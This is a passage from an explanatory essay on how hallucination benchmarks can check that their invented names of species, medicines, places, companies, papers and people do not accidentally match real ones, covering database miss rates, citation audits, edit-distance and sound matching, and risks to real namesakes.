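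The value of a second check depends on how many existing names it finds that the first one missed. *MemoReason* checked its invented names with a Wikipedia lookup, a web search and human review. Wikipedia articles are among the easiest pages for a search engine to find, so the Wikipedia lookup probably catches little that a careful web search would miss. Google Search adds more to a Dolma check, because it covers newer pages and more languages. But both can only find things that someone has written about online. A language model's memory has the same limit, because it comes largely from the same kind of text.

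The overlap is greatest when the same model invents a name and checks it. Bang and colleagues observed that models often recognise their own inventions as nonexistent. A model told to invent something new has already avoided the real names it can recall, if it followed the instruction. Asking it whether the name exists draws on the same memory, so a real name it does not know will pass both times.

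### Measuring the miss rate

A tester can estimate *m* directly by mixing real names in with the invented candidates and running the check on all of them, so that whoever judges the results does not know which are which. The estimate is the share of real names that the check passes as nonexistent.

When a search is tested on real names, the result depends largely on which names are chosen. Almost any search would do well on well-known companies. The sample should resemble the real things that are likely to end up in the test by accident, so a test with invented small-town cafés needs a sample of obscure real cafés in small towns. The sample should also come from a source that the check does not use. Nearly all names copied from websites will turn up in a web search, because they are already online. A tester could copy names from shop signs or a printed local directory instead.

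Jung and Gonen already have much of what they would need to roughly estimate the miss rate. They counted how often the real terms and names in their source lists occur in Dolma, so that they could choose rare and common examples for comparison. The share of all these terms and names with no match in Dolma would estimate the miss rate. The estimate would probably be too low, because most of them come from Wikipedia, Wikidata, Wiktionary and medical datasets, and so refer to things that somebody has already documented.

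A sample of 200 real names is large enough to be useful. If the check misses 20 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. If 30% of candidates are real, that range gives a collision share between about 3% and 6%. If the check misses none of the 200, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. These ranges apply only to the kind of name in the sample, so a test that covers businesses, events and brands needs a separate sample for each.

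## Checking registers and databases

A web search that finds nothing leaves some doubt, because a real thing may have no page online. An official register can sometimes remove that doubt. If a country requires every company to register and publishes the full list, a name missing from the list does not belong to any company there.

A register can show that an entity does not exist if registration is compulsory, so that nothing of the kind can exist without an entry, and the published list is complete, including old entries if the question might be about the past. Few databases meet both conditions. Biologists can describe a species without entering it in any database, and a national list of medicines omits those sold only abroad. An empty result from such a database is the same sort of evidence as an empty web search, and its value depends on how often the search misses things that do exist.

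Testers should name the database they used, because nobody can estimate how much it misses without knowing which one it was. *RepLiQA* (2024), a collection of invented documents for testing how models answer questions about unfamiliar text, quotes the supplier of the documents. The supplier's staff compared the invented people, places and organisations with real ones through "online searches and databases", a phrase that doesn't identify the databases.

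### Species

For *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues invented names for animals, plants and bacteria by swapping words between real scientific names. One is *Penapis lusitanica*, supposedly an animal. They checked these names only against the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), a database run by North American agencies and their partners, and wrote that this made further web searches unnecessary. But ITIS is incomplete, so a name missing from it may still be real.

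| Database | Scientific names or records | Species |
|---|---|---|
| ITIS, as described in *HalluLens* | Over 145,000 | Not stated |
| ITIS, May 2026 | 991,868 | Not stated |
| Catalogue of Life, base release, June 2026 | 5,397,623 | 2,250,638 |
| Catalogue of Life, extended release, May 2026 | 7,851,869 | 2,484,225 |

ITIS's own count is nearly seven times the one in *HalluLens*, so the researchers may have used only part of the database or repeated an old figure. Even the full ITIS database has less than a fifth as many names as the Catalogue of Life, an international list that ITIS helps to produce. According to the Catalogue's *Download* page, the base release includes only sources that experts have scrutinised, while the extended release adds others to fill gaps.

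The Catalogue has more than twice as many names as species, partly because many species have older names that biologists no longer use. A tester should search all the names, since a model that correctly describes a species under an outdated name has not made anything up.

How much harm the gaps in ITIS do depends on how often a recombined name is real to begin with. A scientific name consists of a genus and a second word, the epithet, and biologists use the same epithets in many genera. (*Lusitanica* means Portuguese, and the Portugal laurel is *Prunus lusitanica*.) Let *q* be the share of all species with a given epithet and *k* the number of species in a genus. If epithets were spread evenly, the chance that the genus already contains a species with that epithet would be

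$$p = 1-(1-q)^k$$

The 2025 edition of the Catalogue has about 2.2 million species in 218,000 genera, or roughly ten per genus. For an epithet that 500 species share, *p* is about 0.2% in a genus of ten species and 20% in a genus of 1,000. If the database lacks four-fifths of all real names, the formula for an empty result gives a collision share of about 0.2% for the smaller genus and 17% for the larger one. Most of the recombined species in *HalluLens* are therefore probably invented, but names from large genera need a better check.

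Models accepted the recombined names of species and medicines much more often than the invented businesses, events and brands. For GPT-4o, the fabrication rates were 65.89% and 18.74%, respectively. Accidental matches with real entities are probably too rare to explain much of this difference. A likelier cause is that the genus is often real, so a model can attribute its traits to the invented species.

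The Catalogue of Life is a better check than ITIS, but it is not complete either. Hobern, Barik and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a global list of accepted species VI*, write that no complete global list of described species exists. A description on Global Names' *Catalogue of Life* page puts the Catalogue's coverage at just over 80% of known species, but the same description estimates that taxonomists recognise 2.3 million living species, which would put the base release's coverage at up to 98%. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier edition. Plata and Bánki (2025), in *Catalogue of Life 2025*, report 48,766 newly accepted species names in a single year and acknowledge that some groups still have gaps.

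Because the gaps differ between groups, a tester can choose groups where they are small. ITIS's *Standards* page explains that each genus and higher group in the database is marked to show whether its entry included all known modern species when last reviewed, and in which year that was. The year matters because species added to the group since then may be missing. ITIS's *News* page reports that the database's list of hooded tickspiders, a small order of arachnids, was updated in April 2026 for the first time since 2020. The number of species had grown by 40, and a tester who checked ITIS just before the update would have accepted any of those 40 names as invented.

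A database can also fail to match a name because of how it is written. GBIF (2022), an international network that shares records of where species occur, examined names that it could match only to a broader group such as a genus or family. Some were possibly misspelled or missing from its master list, some were badly formatted, and others referred to hybrids, which such lists cover poorly. Running some known species through the same program before testing invented names is a useful way to check that it finds them.

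Bacteria come closest to having compulsory registration. Münch, Safaei and colleagues explain in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* that a bacterial name becomes official once a particular journal has published it and registers such as NCBI and LPSN have entered it. They invented 200 names, ranging from pairs of English words to Latin ones such as *Escherichia phantasmus*, and report that none appears in those registers or in ATCC, a collection of bacterial cultures. This is strong evidence that none of the names officially belongs to a bacterium, although researchers might have used one provisionally in a paper.

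However, the registers cover only bacteria. One of the 200 names, Silver Pine, is also the common name of a conifer in New Zealand. The researchers' sample question, "What do you know about" followed by the name, does not mention bacteria, so a model could answer it correctly by describing the tree. A register check is sound only if the question specifies what kind of thing the name is supposed to refer to.

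### Medicines

Most countries forbid the sale of a medicine until a regulator has approved it, so a country's register of approved medicines is close to complete. But there is no official worldwide register of brand names, and companies often sell the same drug under different names in different countries. Experimental drugs, herbal remedies and food supplements may not appear on any list of approved medicines.

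Bang and colleagues recombined medicine names as they had species names, then checked the results against a list of 250,000 medicines, which they describe as covering all manufacturers worldwide. The list may be large enough to catch most accidental matches, but its coverage is unknown because there is no official count of all medicines. Names of active ingredients are easier to check than brand names because the World Health Organization maintains a single list of international generic names.

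*What's in a Name?* (2026), which examines whether models guess what a drug does from parts of its name, used Google instead. The testers searched for each invented name and, if Google substituted a similar word, told it to search for the original. They checked the first ten results for a medicine with exactly that spelling and found none for any of the names. This method could catch a foreign brand that a national register omits, but it could miss one whose pages rank lower or use another alphabet.

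An invented drug name that matches a real one would do particular harm in a test where a model can answer "non-existent drug". Checking both databases and the web is safer than checking only one. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared invented drug and disease names with biomedical databases and then searched the web.

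### Places

It is easy to check whether a country exists, because the list of countries is short and public, but much harder to check a town. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses statements about invented places, such as the city of Staakess in the country of Soldovadago. A program made the city names by breaking real names into overlapping groups of three letters, counting how often each group followed another, and stringing groups together at the same frequencies. The results resemble real names, and many are real. Of 500 invented cities, 310 passed a check against GeoNames, a free database of more than ten million places, and only 219 also passed a Google search.

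If every rejection was correct, GeoNames found 190 real names and missed 91, a miss rate of about 32%. The true rate is probably lower, because a search result may refer to a surname or a company rather than a town. GeoNames can still miss a hamlet, a former name or an unusual spelling of a name from another alphabet, so the second search was worthwhile.

Once a careful check has found no real place with an invented name, testers can build other names on it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources models trust when sources conflict, inserts fictional places into 59 templates taken from real newspaper names, such as "[place] Herald". It does the same for government offices, such as a civil registry. A town that does not exist has no newspaper or registry, so checking one place can cover dozens of organisations.

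### Companies, laws and court cases

In Britain, a limited company comes into existence only when Companies House, the official registrar, adds it to the register. The register is free to search and lists more than five million companies. No two of them may have the same name at the same time. A search that finds nothing therefore comes close to proving that no current British limited company has the name.

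Absence from the Companies House register is weaker evidence that a shop does not exist, because sole traders and ordinary partnerships do not have to register, and a limited company may trade under a name other than its registered one. The village grocer's from the earlier example could be missing for either reason. Hong Kong requires nearly every business to register, even a shop with one owner, so its business register would be a useful check on the invented bookstore Storyhouse. In the United States, companies register with individual states rather than nationally. Some organisations combine registers from many countries, but none has a complete world list.

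Official databases work well for recent national laws, because governments generally have to publish a law before it takes effect. The British government's legislation website has every Act passed since 1988 and most earlier ones. Local by-laws and long-repealed laws are harder to find, and people may know a law by a nickname that is not in its title. A question about an invented law should give the country and preferably the year, since Britain alone has passed three Data Protection Acts.

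Records of court decisions are less complete. American federal appeals courts label most of their decisions "unpublished", meaning that they do not set binding precedent, though legal databases still include many of them. But trial courts decide many matters without a written opinion, and judges can seal a case, so a real dispute between two named parties may be missing from every database a tester can search.

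An invented court decision is easier to check if it has a full citation rather than only the parties' names, because the citation gives the volume and page where the text should be. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The volume and page they cited for *Varghese* belonged to a different case, and the clerk of the appeals court they named found no such case.

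### People

There is no usable register of people, and an encyclopaedia is a poor substitute. *Whose Facts Win?* combines the 200 most frequent American first names and surnames and excludes any pair that has an English Wikipedia page. This removes some famous people, but nearly every remaining pair must still belong to someone, as the estimate of 32,000 Michael Smiths suggests. Such matches do little harm in that study because the names only label the sources of conflicting statements. In an invented-entity test, the same check would accept thousands of names that belong to real people.

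Doctors in Britain must be on a public register to practise, and the United States Senate publishes a list of everyone who has served in it. If a question describes an invented person as a British surgeon or a former US senator, the tester can look up the name in a complete list for that role.

### Looking up research papers

Papers are easier to look up than people or shops. Crossref, where many publishers register identifiers for their papers, has records of more than 150 million works. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which gather records from many sources, each list over 200 million. The preprint server arXiv holds more than 2.5 million papers, which may not yet have been peer reviewed. None of these is a compulsory register, and theses, technical reports and workshop papers are often missing.

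*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how a lookup can go wrong. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. İlter withdrew this figure in a second version in November 2026. A new audit of the same papers found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

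The audit looked for fakes among references presumed real, while testers who invent names look for real things among items presumed fake. In both cases, a real item that the search misses looks the same as one that does not exist.

The first version read the references from PDF files, and extracting the text often removed the spaces between words. Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier made of digits, letters and punctuation. When a web address followed the DOI without a space, the program treated both as one identifier. The lookup failed, and the program recorded the identifier as invented. Of the 154 references it classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had identifiers that were cut short.

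Missing spaces also prevented the program from matching titles. In all, the first version classified 939 references as phantoms. İlter traced 731 of them to entries in the authors' source files, and automatic checks confirmed 652 of those as real works. The 208 references without a matching entry seem to have been fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

None of the 939 was a fabrication. The program missed all 13 fabrications, nine of them because it extracted no references from the papers that contained them. This happened with 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 held a third of all the references.

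İlter lists two further errors that affected the statistics and their interpretation. The archived data do not reproduce the figures for individual papers, and the study covered about four and a half months rather than the stated 16.

### Found, not found and not checked

For the second version, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, which yielded 9,281 instead of 5,514. A program looked up each DOI or arXiv identifier and compared the registered title with the cited one. If that did not confirm the reference, the program searched Crossref and OpenAlex. Every reference then received one of seven outcomes.

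| Outcome of the automatic lookup | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 8,645 | 93.1% |
| Partial match with a known title | 277 | 3.0% |
| Web page, software or similar source | 261 | 2.8% |
| Real work with a wrong identifier | 41 | 0.4% |
| Not found | 37 | 0.4% |
| Identifier leads to another work and the title is not found | 12 | 0.1% |
| Not checked | 8 | 0.1% |

The program recorded "not found" only if every search worked and none returned a similar title. If a search failed or the entry contained too little text, the program recorded "not checked", so a failed search never counted as evidence that a work did not exist.

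This rule made a difference in the second round, when İlter searched again for the 326 references that were partial matches, were not found, or had an identifier that led elsewhere. This second search also ended as "not checked" for 23 of them. İlter then reviewed all 326, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts, and found that none of the 23 were fabricated. Sixteen were real scholarly works, and seven were sources such as blog posts or reports. A program that treats an error as "not found" would have counted all 23 against the authors.

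A tester checking invented names should likewise repeat any search that did not work, or drop the name. The tester can easily invent another, whereas an auditor has to report on every reference in a paper.

Even a completed search was weak evidence of fabrication in İlter's audit. Of the 49 references that were not found or had an identifier leading to another work, only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches. Almost all the references in the audit were real, so even a small miss rate produced more false alarms than there were fabricated references. But in a test where nearly all candidates are invented, most names that the search does not find are invented.

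The audit also gives a rough miss rate for papers. İlter finally judged that 8,916 references led to real scholarly works, and the first automatic lookup had failed to confirm 230 of them (2.6%). Only 19 (about 0.2%) were missing from the indexes searched automatically, and İlter found these through other sources such as publishers' pages. Most of the other failures came from changed titles, imperfect matching or damaged entries, so improving the comparison would have helped more than adding another index.

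Those figures are probably too low for other fields. Surveys of language models mostly cite recent papers that are free online, while a chapter in an old book is harder to find. The verdicts are also somewhat uncertain, because no second person checked them independently and İlter judged 280 of the 326 from the record already found, the entry itself and background knowledge. Even if the four unresolved references were all fabricated, the rate would rise only to 0.19%.

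*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found many real works among the failures. It checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, using a program that searched a local copy of the computer science bibliography DBLP, then Google Scholar, then the wider web. The program flagged 2,530 references, which 16 research assistants spent about a month reviewing by hand. They found that 1,301 (51.4%) were real papers and 490 were other sources, such as websites and code repositories. The remaining 739 were invalid, including 136 that pointed to real work with wrong details.

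Asking a language model to decide would have been unreliable. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models whether each of 100 references was valid, when half were. Even with online search enabled, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

### References made of real parts

Nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's audit were **chimeric references**. Each combined plausible details, some of them from real publications, into a paper that does not exist. One cited REPE, a real method, but gave the wrong authors, title, conference and identifier. Another cited Self-Refine, also a real method, with an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

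The Self-Refine reference carried the real paper's correct arXiv identifier, so looking it up led to an existing work. İlter's program also compared authors, but it flagged a similar title with different authors for only two of the nine chimeric references. For five others, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so there were no authors to compare. İlter detected most of the nine only by reading the entries.

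An invented-entity test that makes papers by recombining real titles, authors and journals will contain chimeric references, in which each part may be real even though the combination is not. Checking the parts separately will not settle whether such a paper exists. Scoring is also harder, because a model asked about the false Self-Refine paper may accept the false title and authors but accurately explain how the real method works. A tester who wants to count any detailed answer as a fabrication should invent the paper's central idea as well as its publication details.

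An identifier lookup can also fail for a real work. The publisher ACM displays some identifiers that look like DOIs but were never registered, so looking them up always fails.

### CiteTracer's search in stages

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe CiteTracer, a system that checks references in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. It looks in a local store that contains a copy of DBLP and references it has already verified.
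2. It opens any links in the reference, such as a DOI or a publisher's page.
3. It queries eight scholarly sources at once, including Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and PubMed.
4. It searches the web.

After each stage, CiteTracer compares the details of the reference with the records found so far and stops if they show that the reference is real. It calls a reference fabricated only after all four stages. This order also suits invented names, since one good record is enough to reject a name, but a name should pass only after every search has failed to find it.

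CiteTracer labels references "real", "hallucinated" or, when it cannot safely assign either label, "potential". A reference may be labelled "potential" because it gives an author's name in a different form, such as Kate for Katherine, cites a source that scholarly indexes do not cover, such as a blog post, or includes details that no source records, such as page numbers. In a test on 2,450 references made from real ones, CiteTracer classified 97.55% correctly. Of 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated, it labelled 929 hallucinated, 28 potential and none real.

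For an invented-entity test, the most serious mistake is calling a real item fabricated. CiteTracer did this with 34 of 1,023 real references (3.3%) when it received them as structured text. The rate rose to 6.8% with PDF files, again because of poor text extraction. Both rates are probably higher for obscure papers, because the real references came from databases that CiteTracer itself searches, such as Crossref and DBLP, so the sample could not include papers missing from all its sources.

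The middle class does not protect such papers either, because CiteTracer sends a reference with no supporting evidence to the part of the system that judges hallucinations. Li, Lin and Ma warn that incomplete records can lead to false verdicts and recommend that a person check every flagged reference. For a test with invented papers, a simpler policy is to discard everything in the middle class and search by hand for a sample of the rest.

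### Indexes that list papers that do not exist

An entry in an index does not always prove that a paper exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined references in 17,842 papers from three series of language technology conferences. An automatic search flagged 2,950 papers as possibly containing a reference to a nonexistent work, and a manual check confirmed 295.

One of the references Sakai and colleagues traced was to a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Google Scholar lists it with three authors, but the team found no such paper by those authors at the meeting and no paper with a similar title anywhere else. At least one other paper cites it. An author who trusted Google Scholar could have copied the reference without using a language model.

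Xu and colleagues describe a similar entry for a 2018 paper on detecting malicious changes to computer chips. It appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The volume and page numbers do not match the journal's records, and the journal's archive does not contain the paper. Xu and colleagues suggest that such references may point to internal or restricted documents, so a document may exist that outsiders cannot read.

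When a tester is checking invented papers, a false index entry usually means only that the tester has to discard a title. False entries do more damage when a tester takes real papers from an index to measure the miss rate. The tester would then treat a nonexistent paper as real and count a search that correctly failed to find it as a miss.

The safest way to confirm that a paper does not exist is to check the publisher's or conference's own records. Xu and colleagues found a reference to "Heimdallr", supposedly a paper from OSDI 2021, a conference on operating systems. They found nothing in Google Scholar or DBLP, but either index could have been incomplete. They then went through the complete proceedings and established that the conference had published no such paper. A tester who assigns an invented paper to a particular conference and year can do the same, because the table of contents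 lists every paper published there.

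## Names that nearly match something real

A search for an exact name misses real things whose names differ by a few letters. The invented bookstore Storyhouse, for example, nearly matches Ztoryhome, a café that opened in late March 2024 in Sai Ying Pun, on Hong Kong Island. South China Morning Post's *Cafe, bookstore, gallery* (2024) describes the café's book corner and upstairs art gallery. The owner, Alice Lee Hoi-yee, had previously run a Hong Kong bookstore named Cabinet of Stories and an online platform that began as Storyteller.

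This doesn't make the test item wrong, because Bang and colleagues ask about a bookstore named Storyhouse, and the café Ztoryhome has a different name. But someone who types "Storyhouse" may have misheard or misremembered "Ztoryhome", and a model might describe the café in reply. Whether that reply is a fabrication depends on how the model presents it.

If the model replies that it has no information about a Storyhouse in Hong Kong but that the user may mean Ztoryhome, it has corrected a possible typing error without making anything up. Jung and Gonen count such replies as abstentions, which seems right because the user learns that the two names differ.

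If the model instead describes Storyhouse as a café in Sai Ying Pun with picture books and a gallery upstairs, it has confused two names. The details are true of a real business, not invented, but the user will come away with the wrong name for it.

If the details fit no such business, the reply is a fabrication. Bang and colleagues print a sample reply about a bookstore with a unique collection of novels, which is probably a fabrication because Ztoryhome's book corner concentrates on picture books. Some of the models could hardly have known about the café anyway, because the tested versions of Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku date from 29 February and 7 March 2024, before it opened.

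### Four kinds of near match

The invented name may be a **spelling variant** of something real. The benchmark by Jung and Gonen includes "constantflow element", which differs from "constant flow element" only by a missing space. A scorer who marks an explanation of constant flow elements as a fabrication is penalising the model for correctly interpreting a typing error.

A **similar name** can also belong to a different thing, as with Ztoryhome. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model might explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. The explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the question.

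Sometimes the **same name** belongs to something of another kind or in another place. The Storyhouse in Chester is an arts centre, and dsm Magazine's *Love Letters* (2024) describes Storyhouse Bookpub, a bookstore that Abbey Paxton opened in Des Moines, Iowa, in 2021. A shared name can be dangerous with medicines. *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, mentions a patient who took digoxin instead of diltiazem. Companies sold both drugs as Dilacor, but in different countries.

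Finally, an invented person may share a name with a **private person**. The estimates from census data suggest this is almost unavoidable with common names. Details the model makes up may then be false statements about a real person.

### Counting the changes between two spellings

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the usual measure of how far apart two spellings are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other. The edit distance between "Storyhouse" and "Ztoryhome" is three, because the S is replaced with Z, the u is replaced with m, and the second s is deleted.

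A program finds the smallest number by working up from the beginnings of the names. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of one name and the first *j* characters of the other. Turning *i* characters into nothing takes *i* deletions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and likewise *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value follows from three earlier ones:

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\D(i,j-1)+1\\D(i-1,j-1)+\delta\end{cases}$$

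Here *δ* is 0 if the two characters at that point are the same and 1 if they differ. The three lines correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

Three changes matter more in a short name than in a long one, so testers often divide the distance by the length of the longer name. For Storyhouse and Ztoryhome, this gives 3/10 = 0.3. The table compares that pair with four others. Spaces count as characters, but differences in capitalization don't count as changes.

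| Invented name | Other name | Changes | Divided by longer length | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constantflow element | constant flow element | 1 | 0.05 | Same thing |
| vibratory coefficients | vibration coefficients | 3 | 0.14 | Different meaning |
| Storyhouse | Ztoryhome | 3 | 0.30 | Different name in the same city |
| Storyhouse | Storyhouse Bookpub | 8 | 0.44 | Bookstore in another country |
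| Hama Battle of Fort | Battle of Hama Fort | 10 | 0.53 | Same words in another order |

The distance between two names doesn't show whether they mean the same thing or are unrelated. A cutoff of 0.2, which Jung and Gonen used in one of their analyses, would include the two kinds of coefficients but leave out Ztoryhome. Raising it to 0.3 would include Ztoryhome, along with every ten-letter name that differs from Storyhouse by three letters.

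Longer names need other comparisons as well. Putting the words of each name in alphabetical order makes the two versions of the Hama battle's name identical. Also checking whether one name contains another finds Storyhouse Bookpub.

### Comparing sounds

A user who has only heard a name may spell it quite differently. The simplest sound-matching programs give each name a code based on its consonants. Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, keeps the first letter and turns the next few consonants into digits, so Smith and Smyth both become S530. But Storyhouse becomes S362 and Ztoryhome becomes Z365, so a search for matching codes would miss the pair.

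Finer methods line up the sounds of two names and score how similar each pair is. S and z are very similar, since they differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. If the tester treats them as the same sound, two changes remain between the names, and the distance falls from 0.3 to 0.2. But pronunciation varies between speakers. The FDA gives the example of Kaletra, which some people pronounce "Kuh-let-ra" but its maker pronounces "Kuh-lee-tra".

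A model might also connect two names by their meaning. Asked about Storyhouse, it might describe Lee's earlier bookstore, Cabinet of Stories, and no comparison of letters or sounds would flag the match. Such connections are common among companies. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) examined 13,716 links between suppliers to the US government and their parent companies, and found that the two names shared no distinctive word in 23.5% of them, as with Blue Aerospace and its owner Heico. The best of five matching methods recognised only 4.2% of these links in the test data. A tester has to read about the businesses to find them.

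### How the FDA compares medicine names

Medicine names that look or sound alike can lead patients to take the wrong drug, so the FDA checks each proposed brand name for near matches. It uses a program called POCA (Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis), which compares the name with those in drug databases and gives each pair a similarity score. POCA uses an algorithm called ALINE to align the sounds. Since 2016, its spelling comparison has given more weight to the beginning of the name, especially the first three letters, because electronic prescribing had changed the kinds of errors that people reported.

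The FDA then sorts the pairs by a score that combines spelling and sound.

| Combined score | Group | What the FDA does next |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Highly similar | Treats the pair as a concern, because different doses often fail to prevent mix-ups |
| 55% to 69% | Moderately similar | Checks whether the strengths or doses overlap, then compares the names in detail |
| 54% or less | Low similarity | Generally accepts the name unless other evidence suggests confusion |

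An earlier draft counted only scores of 49 or less as low similarity, according to *FDA's POCA Scoring System for New Drug Names*, an article by the law firm Troutman. The FDA says it based the current 55% threshold on validation of the program.

Troutman also explains that the combined score in the draft was generally the average of the spelling and sound scores. An average can hide a high score on one of the two. Names that score 80% for spelling and 50% for sound would average 65%, which counts as only moderately similar. The FDA therefore has similar concerns about any pair that reaches 70% on either score alone.

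The score only selects pairs for closer inspection. Reviewers work through a checklist that asks, for example, whether the names begin with different letters, differ in length by at least two letters or have different numbers of syllables. The FDA also tests how health professionals on its staff interpret a proposed name in simulated use. If a small study produces a mix-up, mix-ups are likely in practice, but a small study without one proves little, because the FDA calculates that detecting an error rate of one in 1,000 would take a sample of about 26,000.

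Testers can use POCA too, since anyone can search it online. FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* lists its sources, which include RxNorm and the agency's own database of approved drugs. Most are updated monthly. They mainly cover the American market, so POCA could miss a foreign brand like the other Dilacor.

It is less clear that testers should adopt the thresholds. The FDA chose them to prevent mix-ups by people who write, read and hear prescriptions, and language models may confuse different pairs of names. POCA seems most useful for listing similar real names, which the tester can then look up.

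### How common near matches are

Jung and Gonen measured near matches in two ways. They began with the 2,260 invented names that they had also checked with Google Search, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for variants of each name that kept its meaning. The model produced 6,269 variants for 2,224 of the names. At least one variant appeared in Dolma for 156 of the 2,260 names (6.9%).

The researchers inspected 42 of those 156 names and found that in 13 cases the variant did not mean the same thing. "Vibration coefficients", for instance, is not another way of writing "vibratory coefficients". If the 42 were typical, about 108 of the 156 names would have a true variant, or 4.8% of all 2,260. Jung and Gonen therefore treat 6.9% as an upper bound, but it covers only the variants that Gemini suggested, and there may be others.

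The other analysis examined what models wrote. When asked about an invented name, a model sometimes describes something with a slightly different name without mentioning the change. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution. They collected fabricated answers that did not contain the exact name in the question, extracted the name the model had used instead, and measured the distance between the two names.

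| Answers that the judge counted as fabricated | Answers | Names asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name missing from the answer | 3,656 | 1,093 |
| Replacement within a distance of 0.2 | 1,828 | 627 |
| Close replacement not found in Dolma | 1,501 | 521 |
| Close replacement found in Dolma | 327 | 106 |

In 82% of the answers that replaced the name with a similar one, the new name was also missing from Dolma. A model that adjusts a name may therefore just be tidying the spelling before making up a description, rather than matching the name to something real.

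Jung and Gonen inspected 97 of the 327 answers whose replacement occurred in Dolma. These covered 50 of the names asked about. The replacement was the same thing for 25 names and something different for 20, and they could not decide about the other five. So even when an altered name is close to the original and appears in real text, it seems to be just another spelling only about half the time.

The researchers did not count silent substitutions above the cutoff of 0.2, because they found many extraction errors there and many answers that disclosed the change to the user. A silent substitution of Ztoryhome for Storyhouse would fall into this range and go uncounted.

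### What to do with a near match

The simplest policy is to drop every invented name that has a real neighbour. Scoring then stays easy, because no answer can correctly describe a neighbour that the tester has found. But this policy also makes the test easier, because it removes the plausible names that Jung and Gonen found most likely to make models fabricate. It would remove almost all the names from some tests, such as *What's in a Name?*, which only works if the invented drug names share parts with real ones.

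Keeping the near matches preserves the hard cases, but it also keeps some questions whose names are just misspellings of real ones. Jung and Gonen kept theirs and repeated the analysis without the 156 names that had attested variants, which changed the fabrication rates by only 0.36 percentage points on average. Publishing both results is sensible for a large test, but it does not help a tester who wants to quote a single answer as an example of fabrication, because that answer might be about something real with a similar name.

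If something elsewhere has the same name, the tester can add a description that excludes it. For example, "a bookstore in Hong Kong" rules out the arts centre in Chester and the bookstore in Des Moines. Descriptions are especially useful for generic names, which could fit many things. Two English speakers rated how specific names sounded on a five-point scale, and Jung and Gonen's invented entities averaged 2.64, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones.

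Adding a description does less to rule out a misspelling, because a user who gets the name wrong may also get the district or opening year wrong. A model could therefore still reasonably suggest Ztoryhome. Extra details may also make the invented thing sound more real, so all the questions in a test should contain about the same amount of detail.

Scoring near matches separately is the most informative policy. The tester lists the real entities with similar names in advance, then sorts the replies into abstentions, open corrections, silent substitutions and inventions. To recognise a silent substitution, the tester can ask the same model about the real entity. If the model gives the same correct details under both names, it has probably confused them.

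This requires someone to read and check the replies, which invented names were meant to avoid, but the workload is manageable. In a test of 2,000 names, if 6.9% had a near match, that would be 138 names. If a model gave substantive answers about a third of those, someone would have to read 46 replies.

The best policy depends on the kind of match. An invented name that is only a spelling variant of a real one should be removed, because a question about it has a correct answer. If something real has the same name but is in another place, a description is usually enough to tell the two apart. Names that resemble the name of a different real thing are worth keeping and scoring separately, especially for medicines, where an accurate description of the wrong drug could do more harm than an obviously invented one.

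### People who share an invented name

A near match with a real person's name can affect that person as well as the score. If a tester invents a surgeon and publishes a model's answer about her, a real woman with that name may find false statements about herself online. A search engine or a later model could then repeat them without the explanation that the surgeon was invented.

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) gives examples of such statements. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who is not widely known and has no known namesakes, asked language models for his own biography and checked every answer himself. Of the 33 models in his full results, 20 made at least one factual error. The errors included a wrong birth year, the wrong university for his doctorate, awards he never won and an interest in photography.

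Those details are mostly harmless or flattering, but he had asked a neutral question. Asking why an invented surgeon lost her licence encourages the model to make up misconduct, which could harm a real surgeon with the same name.

Jung and Gonen avoided the problem by leaving people out. One of their sources, PopQA, is a set of questions about real people, works and places. Citing privacy, they removed every entry whose role in a question identified it as a person, such as anything with a place of birth. As a result, their benchmark cannot measure how often models make up biographies.

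Besides choosing rare names and checking registers, testers who ask about people can avoid questions that assume a crime, an illness or a scandal. When they publish examples, they can replace the name and any identifying details. They can also follow Monperrus and ask about themselves or volunteers. Because these people are real, someone has to check each claim, but they have agreed to the test and know the right answers.

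An abstention does no harm even if the invented person has a real namesake. One model's answer to Monperrus was that there was no widely recognised figure with his name. He accepts this as correct, although it included no biography. For a private person, declining to give details is a good answer whether or not the model's training data mentions them.

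## Things that became real after the test was built

An invented name can pass every check and still belong to something real a year later, because a company has given it to a printer or a parliament has used it for a law. An "invented" label that was correct when the tester applied it can therefore become wrong even if nobody changes the test.

### The four dates that matter

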